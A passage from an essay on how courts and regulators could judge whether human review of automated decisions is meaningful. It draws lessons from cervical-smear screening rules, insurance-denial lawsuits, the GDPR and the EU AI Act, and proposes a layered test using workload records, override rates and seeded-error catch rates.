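In the first national test, in 2005, between 9% and 41% of people failed, depending on their job category (Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smear Doctors Defend Know-How*). The House passed a bill, supported by the College of American Pathologists, to suspend the tests for at least a year. In 2009, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* proposed updating the test to reflect changes in practice. The regulation's amendment history lists no change to the test between 2003 and 2023.

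Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College's cytopathology committee, told Paxton that the tests had mostly made people better at taking tests. Slides that get unanimous agreement tend to be the clearest ones, so in her view the test doesn't identify people who perform badly in daily work. Her colleague Michael Henry thought the first round might have removed some people who shouldn't have been reading smears.

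Moriarty considered workload limits much more effective. Before 1988, some cytotechnologists had quotas of over 200 slides a day without a machine to help, and she counted the limits among the main reasons that quality had improved. Her opinion is informed but would be difficult to prove, because laboratories also introduced rescreening, better slide preparation, imaging machines and tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

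The evidence that workload matters is stronger than the evidence that 100 is the right limit. Moriarty said that studies had found that readers detect fewer abnormalities as they read more slides, but that regulators had chosen the original figures "without any scientific backing". Professional recommendations in CAP Today are for average productivity of no more than 70 slides a day, counted by the FDA's method. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, argued that almost any lower limit would help but that changing the numbers wouldn't be enough.

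Lower limits also have a drawback. Opponents of CLIA argued that it would make smears more expensive and so reduce screening among the women at greatest risk, according to *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA '88)* (1992).

The regulation forbids laboratories from using the ceiling as a performance target, but they have an obvious temptation to do so. Moriarty had heard rumours of employers telling staff to stay until they had finished 200 machine-sorted slides, although she knew of nobody who did this. Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had an individual limit set at the maximum. They can't all be equally good, so many supervisors were probably treating the individual assessment as a formality.

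Enforcement was weak inside laboratories too. Bredt had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff exceeding the limit. He found violations himself with a calculator, and the laboratory had usually missed them because it checked the number of slides but not the hours. After a violation, someone has to re-examine every slide the staff member read that day.

### Which features would work elsewhere

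The easiest feature of the smear-screening rules to copy is the record of cases and hours, which none of the six state insurance laws expressly requires. A ceiling based on those records would stop the worst rubber-stamping without anyone having to assess a reviewer's judgment. Under the smear-screening limit, the Cigna medical director who denied 121,000 claims in two months would have had to stop at 8,000 over 40 working days, even if each claim had counted as only half a slide.

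Setting a workload limit would be harder for insurance claims, because smears are unusually uniform. Each smear is one slide from one patient, and the reader looks for the same few kinds of abnormality. One insurance claim may depend on a single missing code and another on a 300-page hospital file. Regulators could give them different weights, as the FDA did for full and partial reviews, but insurers would then have a reason to classify difficult claims as easy.

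Rescreening transfers well to any work in which the second reviewer can see what the first one saw. A hospital could have a second radiologist read 10% of the scans on which the first agreed with the software. Rescreening would be less useful for checking a triage nurse's decisions, because a colleague can't examine the patient as he was an hour earlier.

The test depends most on having a known answer. Biopsies and later scans can often provide one for a suspected tumour, though perhaps not for months. Nothing comparable shows whether a treatment was medically necessary or a job applicant deserved an interview. An insurer could test its reviewers only on requests on which three doctors agreed, but those would tend to be the easy ones, so reviewers could pass without being able to judge the requests that patients and insurers dispute.

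## What the cases share, and criteria a court could apply

To decide whether a review was meaningful, courts and regulators have examined the software, the reviewer's powers, her conduct or her results.

| Law or case | What it examines | Who must prove it | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Article 22A, as the ICO reads it | Powers and conduct, decision by decision | The organisation | Whether someone considered this person's data before the decision took effect |
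| GDPR Article 22, Uber appeal | Conduct | Uber, in practice | What the team did about each driver, such as an interview |
| GDPR Article 22, SCHUFA | How closely decisions followed the score | Unsettled, because the bank was open about its practice | Share of low scorers refused |
| Cigna and UnitedHealth suits | Conduct, compared with the insurer's promise | The patients | Time logs, staff records and individual case files |
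| California's insurance law | Conduct | The regulator, if it seeks a penalty | Which information the clinician considered |
| FDA exemption for software | The product | The developer | The screen and the labelling |
| Malpractice | Conduct, and whether it caused harm | The patient | Expert witnesses, helped by imaging logs |
| Cervical smear rules | Workload and results | The laboratory, which must keep records | Slide counts, hours, rescreening and test scores |

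Only the smear-screening rules routinely measure whether reviewers catch errors. Most of the other tests depend on conduct, so whoever has to prove the case needs records of it. A clearer definition of "meaningful" probably wouldn't have helped Uber in Amsterdam, or the three Cigna patients who couldn't show that PxDx had processed their claims.

### Clear failures and disputed cases

Some reviews fail on any sensible definition:

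- Nobody looked at the case before the decision took effect, as the Dutch regulator found with Uber's temporary suspensions.
- The reviewer signed a batch without opening the files, as former employees said of Cigna's doctors.
- She could see only the recommendation, so she had nothing to check it against.
- Her employer would punish her for disagreeing, as the plaintiffs allege about UnitedHealth.

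*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control without the substance. A court can recognise such arrangements without deciding what good judgment is.

In the disputed cases, the reviewer did at least some review. An insurance doctor spends two minutes on a request, reads the software's summary and one clinic note, and accepts its recommendation. A radiologist studies mainly the area the software outlined. A loan officer reads every file and follows the score 97% of the time. Whether each did enough depends partly on what the review was supposed to achieve, which few statutes specify.

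### What the reviewer is for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers often put a person into an automated process without saying what she should do. It lists nine possible roles. She might correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, take responsibility, or slow the process down. She might also be there to show that somebody has done something about the risks, preserve a human job, or help people use the system.

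The reviewer's role affects what a court should test. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who only explains decisions needs to understand how the software reached them but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, doesn't need the power to change them. The share of errors a reviewer catches is a fair measure of her work if her job is to correct them, but almost irrelevant if her job is to explain decisions. If a patient complains that nobody considered his side, a reviewer who never read his letter has failed him, even if she catches 90% of errors.

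Legislators may struggle to agree on a role for human reviewers, since vague wording helps a bill pass. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead require organisations to state what their reviewers are for. An organisation that defended its answer well might face less scrutiny. One that refused to answer, or answered inaccurately, might face a fine or a presumption of bad faith in court.

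But organisations would be tempted to choose the easiest role. An insurer could declare that its doctors' role is to explain denials, and so never have to show that they prevent wrong ones. Its declaration should therefore add to its legal duties without replacing any of them. If the law doesn't specify a role, a court could treat error correction as the default in medicine and health insurance, because the main danger there is a wrong recommendation that nobody notices.

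### Article 14 and the four conditions

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does state a purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
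- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Like the FDA's exemption, these requirements mostly concern what the overseer is able to do. They don't expressly require her to examine any particular patient's scan.

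No court has yet tested the wording of Article 14, because the EU postponed it. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system already on the market before the cut-off date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

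In one respect, the Act is harder to evade than Article 22 of the GDPR. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft guidelines, involving a person has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. A company therefore can't escape the Act by adding a reviewer for show.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, tried to give courts a clearer idea of what "effective" means. In their view, an overseer is effective if she has:

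- causal power, meaning a real ability to change the outcome;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise the risk and what to do about it;
- self-control, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

The hospital doctor with 100 recommendations has causal power over all of them, but by the 80th she may be too tired to concentrate. An insurance reviewer whose bonus depends on denials may lack only fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the Act barely addresses intentions, because it concerns what people do. A court could still consider the bonus scheme without trying to establish what the reviewer intended. Job design may also help, since *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that people are more likely to have suitable intentions if the work is motivating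 and satisfying.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave their conditions vague. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't try to settle how much is enough in a given context. The conditions therefore give a court good questions to ask, but no threshold for passing. They also cover only whether a reviewer is able to review effectively. A doctor could satisfy all four and still skip one patient's scan, so the court also needs evidence of what she did in that case.

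### A test in three layers

A court or regulator could check the preconditions for review, then the reviewer's conduct, then how well review performs across many cases.

| Layer | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions: authority | Could she change the result without being penalised? | Override function, pay and discipline records |
| Preconditions: timing | Did the case reach her before the decision took effect? | Timestamps |
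| Preconditions: information | Could she see evidence other than the recommendation? | The screen and files as they were that day |
| Preconditions: competence | Could she do the task without the software? | Her results on known cases, unaided |
| Conduct: time | Did she spend long enough to read what the case required? | Access logs |
| Conduct: independent assessment | Did she form her own view first, or check the recommendation against other evidence? | First opinion, files opened, calls made |
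| Conduct: reasons | Did she give reasons specific to this case, whether or not she agreed? | Notes, compared with the logs |
| Performance: catch rate | Do the organisation's reviewers detect enough wrong recommendations? | Seeded errors and second readings |

Every precondition should be necessary, so a review that lacks any of them isn't meaningful, however long it took. Formal authority isn't enough if reviewers are penalized for using it, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for overrides to have no negative career consequences when managers judge staff on speed. It also recommends training with cases known to be wrong.

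A court should weigh the evidence of conduct as a whole, because each item is easy to fake alone but harder to fake consistently with the rest. If a doctor's note cites a blood test but the log has no record of her opening it, the note is evidence against her. Either an opinion formed before seeing the AI's recommendation or a check of that recommendation against other evidence should count as independent assessment, because it isn't clear that making doctors answer first improves their final decisions.

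Suppose the insurance doctor who spent two minutes on her review works in a state that has adopted this test, and that she has all the preconditions. The clinic note records that physiotherapy was making the patient worse. If she read the note and her reasons explain why the plan's physiotherapy requirement should still apply, she passes, even if another doctor would have approved the request. If she read only the software's summary and pasted in its draft reasons, she fails. If she opened the note but wrote only "criteria not met", the evidence is ambiguous, and the result may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

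How much each layer matters depends on the legal question. To classify one decision as human or automated, a court needs evidence of the preconditions and the conduct in that case. In a malpractice claim, the same evidence helps show whether the doctor took reasonable care. Performance is most useful to a regulator deciding whether a hospital may keep using its review process.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists and experiments. Checklists are easy to apply, but oversight that doesn't work can pass them. Experiments measure whether oversight works, but they need time and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. The paper suggests combining the two, for instance by experimenting when a checklist gives an unclear answer. The three layers combine them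 in a similar way, since an auditor can check most preconditions from a list, but measuring the catch rate requires an experiment.

A checklist can even recommend something harmful. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for employers, including whether they have adopted measures against over-reliance, such as showing several alternative outputs instead of a single prediction. But in a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses followed wrong advice more often than those who saw one. An employer or hospital could therefore meet this criterion and make its decisions worse.

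### What an override rate can prove

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software built and tested by AI, takes the view that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. Whether that is fair depends on the numbers. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of them and never rejects a right one. She overrides 2.5% of recommendations on average, so the chance that she overrides none of 200 is

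(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)²⁰⁰ = 0.975²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%.

A log of 200 straight approvals therefore makes it hard to believe that she catches half the errors. But if only 1% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who does catch half the errors has a 37% chance of overriding none of 200, so the log proves little. Evidence as strong as in the first example would require about 1,000 straight approvals. These calculations also assume that errors occur independently and that someone knows the software's error rate.

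The 0.6% is the chance that a reviewer who catches half the errors would produce such a log. A court should not treat it as the chance that this reviewer was doing her job, which also depends on the other evidence about her.

A reviewer who does override recommendations may still be useless. If e is the software's error rate, c the catch rate and f the share of right recommendations that she wrongly rejects, then

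override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

Even if the court knows the override rate and the error rate, it can't work out both c and f from this equation. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 25. The first overrides only wrong recommendations, leaving 25 errors. The second overrides only right ones, leaving the 50 original errors and adding 25 more. Both have an override rate of 2.5%, but the second leaves 75 errors, three times as many as the first.

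A minimum override rate would be a bad rule. If an employer required its staff to reject 3% of recommendations, a reviewer could meet the quota by rejecting some at random. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases.

### Measuring the catch rate

Seeded errors give a more direct measure. A hospital places known wrong recommendations among real ones and counts how many its doctors reject, while making sure that none of the seeded errors affects a patient's treatment. If a doctor catches 15 of 50, her catch rate is 30%, but so small a sample leaves her true rate uncertain. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 19% to 44%.

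If the regulator required a catch rate of 50%, she would clearly fall short. A doctor who caught 22 of 50 would have an interval of about 31% to 58%, so the result would be inconclusive. A margin of about five points either side of 30% would require roughly 320 seeded errors, which is a lot for one doctor but manageable for a large department that pools its results.

Reviewing seeded cases takes little time. At 72 seconds each, 50 cases take a doctor an hour, and at five minutes each they take a little over four. Creating realistic errors and confirming the right answers may take longer. For a small clinic that reviews 200 cases a year, 50 seeded cases would add a quarter to the workload, so it would probably need to share test cases with others. Langer and colleagues warn that small businesses without compliance departments may find uncertain oversight rules especially hard to handle.

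A catch rate can also be gamed. A doctor who rejected every recommendation would catch all 50 errors, so the hospital also has to report how many correct recommendations she rejected. Management could plant obvious errors, or staff could learn to recognise the fake patients. An outside body could reduce both problems by choosing the cases and varying their difficulty. But it couldn't plant kinds of error that nobody has thought of, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) stresses that planted errors measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds planted.

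Even a precise catch rate is weak evidence of whether a doctor examined a particular patient's file. A doctor with a 30% rate may have examined three files in ten, caught every error in them and ignored the other seven. Or she may have examined every file and missed most of the errors because they were hard to see. If she missed an error in a patient's scan, the first explanation implies that she never examined his file, and the second implies that she did. The access log for his scan would help to distinguish the two.

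The distinction matters less across all of a hospital's reviews with one tool. If the tool makes 500 errors a year and doctors catch 30%, about 350 get past them either way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that oversight may be spread across frontline operators, experts who handle borderline cases, developers and compliance staff. A test of one doctor's performance would miss corrections that a colleague makes later.

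The pass mark should depend on what reviewers can achieve. If experienced colleagues with plenty of time catch 40 of the same 50 errors, the hospital should find out why its doctor caught 15. Workload is one likely reason. If the colleagues catch only 17, giving her more time probably won't help.

### When review can't make the software safe

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this second situation is common. He examined 41 policy documents and found that none of those calling for "meaningful" oversight defined the term precisely. These policies shared the ideas that the reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. Green argues that none of these is a dependable safeguard, because people often override algorithms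 in ways that make decisions worse, explanations can increase misplaced trust, and automation bias persists even after training.

Green has a second objection, which would apply even if oversight worked. A law that requires a human reviewer can make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame for its errors to the person using it. After a facial recognition system led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the technology were more responsible than the officers.

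The evidence has become more mixed since Green wrote. In Everett and colleagues' trial, for example, physicians using a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration did about as well as the AI alone. Green left open how far better design could improve oversight. But his objection remains strong against any test based only on preconditions and conduct, because a hospital could pass such a test with doctors who work carefully but catch almost none of the AI's errors.

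The performance layer answers part of the objection by requiring evidence that review works. For this to help patients, the organisation has to bear the consequences of a poor result. If competent doctors with enough time can't catch a tool's dangerous errors, the hospital should improve the tool, restrict its use or withdraw it, rather than discipline the doctors, which would repeat what happened in Detroit.

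Courts should not accept evidence that doctors review software's recommendations well as proof that the software was fit to use. A hospital might show that its doctors catch 80% of the errors planted to test them, while the software treats one group of patients unfairly in a way the test didn't cover.

Green's criticism of the *Loomis* sentencing case also shows why a court shouldn't rely on a reviewer's claim that the software made no difference. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the risk score. Green replies that a score that may not change any decision has no use, and that people often don't notice its influence on them. An insurance doctor who honestly testifies that she would have denied the request anyway may therefore be wrong.

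### Presumptions, burdens of proof and safe harbours

A legal presumption, which a court must accept unless the other side disproves it, can reduce the uncertainty that the criteria leave. For example, the law could presume that a review wasn't meaningful if the reviewer spent less time than she needed to read the required documents. Reading 600 words of clinic notes at 240 words a minute takes two and a half minutes. If an insurance doctor spent 20 seconds on them, the insurer would have to explain why that was enough, perhaps by showing that the plan excluded the treatment and one line settled the matter. Unlike a fixed minimum time, this presumption would allow quick reviews of easy cases.

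The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, so it decides many of the cases that the criteria can't. It should usually fall on the organisation, which chose the software and holds the logs. A careful organisation could lose because its records are poor, but the law can reduce that risk by specifying in advance what to keep. A basic record, most of which software could log automatically, would include when the reviewer opened the case, which documents she viewed, any first opinion and the final decision.

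In a malpractice claim, shifting the whole burden of proof would be too harsh. A missing log may be the hospital's fault rather than the doctor's, and a poor review may have made no difference to the patient. A fairer rule would let the court presume, against the hospital only, that nobody reviewed the scan properly. The patient would still have to prove that a proper review would have helped him.

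A safe harbour, by contrast, protects an organisation that meets stated conditions. The AI Act has a limited version. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that standards carrying a "presumption of conformity" offer companies legal certainty, and that the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one on human oversight. Until the standards are ready, companies have to rely on guidance such as the practical recommendations from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025).

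The German standards institute, DIN, published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to DIN's table of contents, the draft has clauses on reaction time, overload, override functions and, most usefully, testing for automation bias. This suggests the standard may go beyond a checklist of training certificates and stop buttons. However, CEN and CENELEC (2025) have decided to speed up their AI standards. If the public consultation on a draft goes well, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version, so companies might benefit from the presumption while following a standard with known defects.

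Sterz and colleagues point out that the presumption isn't conclusive. In a dispute, a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective. That protects people from a weak standard, but a company can follow the standard and still lose the case.

A safe harbour for review should require all three layers, because a safe harbour based on preconditions alone would reward paperwork. An outside body would measure the catch rate, and the hospital would have to act on a poor result. A substantial change to the software should suspend the protection until the hospital has tested its reviewers again. The protection should apply only to regulators' fines. If it also barred patients' claims, an injured patient could lose compensation because the hospital's doctors had done well on other people's scans.

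### Sector rules under a general standard

No single pass mark would suit smears, insurance claims and job applications. A legislature could instead require meaningful review in general terms and let regulators write precise rules for particular kinds of work. Article 14 already requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from certain high-risk biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. Separate verification matters because two reviewers who see each other's answers may be little better than one.

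Crootof and colleagues describe how American regulators have done this for other work with complex machines. Federal railway rules are detailed enough to limit displays to seven colours and specify where on the screen urgent information should appear. Nuclear regulators license reactors and provide hundreds of pages of guidance on control rooms. For some medical devices, the FDA requires tests with users but gives more general advice on design, presumably because devices and their users vary more.

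These rules are expensive to write and follow, and Crootof and colleagues accept that the rules may be harder to justify where mistakes don't threaten lives. A regulator could start with work that is frequent, fairly uniform and dangerous to get wrong, such as reading chest scans. Disputed insurance claims vary more, so the rules for them may sensibly go no further than listing the documents to consider. In either case, the rules should be a minimum, because a reviewer could satisfy them and still ignore an obvious warning in a patient's file.

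The railway requirement that designers document their assumptions about how people will perform, so that others can later compare them with experience, would be especially useful in hospitals. A hospital whose rota allows 72 seconds for each scan would have to state how many of the software's errors it expects doctors to catch in that time. It could not then argue after an accident that whatever its doctors achieved was the best anyone could expect, a kind of excuse that Langer and colleagues warn about. If the hospital had assumed that doctors would catch 50% of the errors, found that they caught 30%, and kept the same rota, an injured patient would have strong evidence that the hospital had been careless, whatever the doctor was thinking when she approved his scan.
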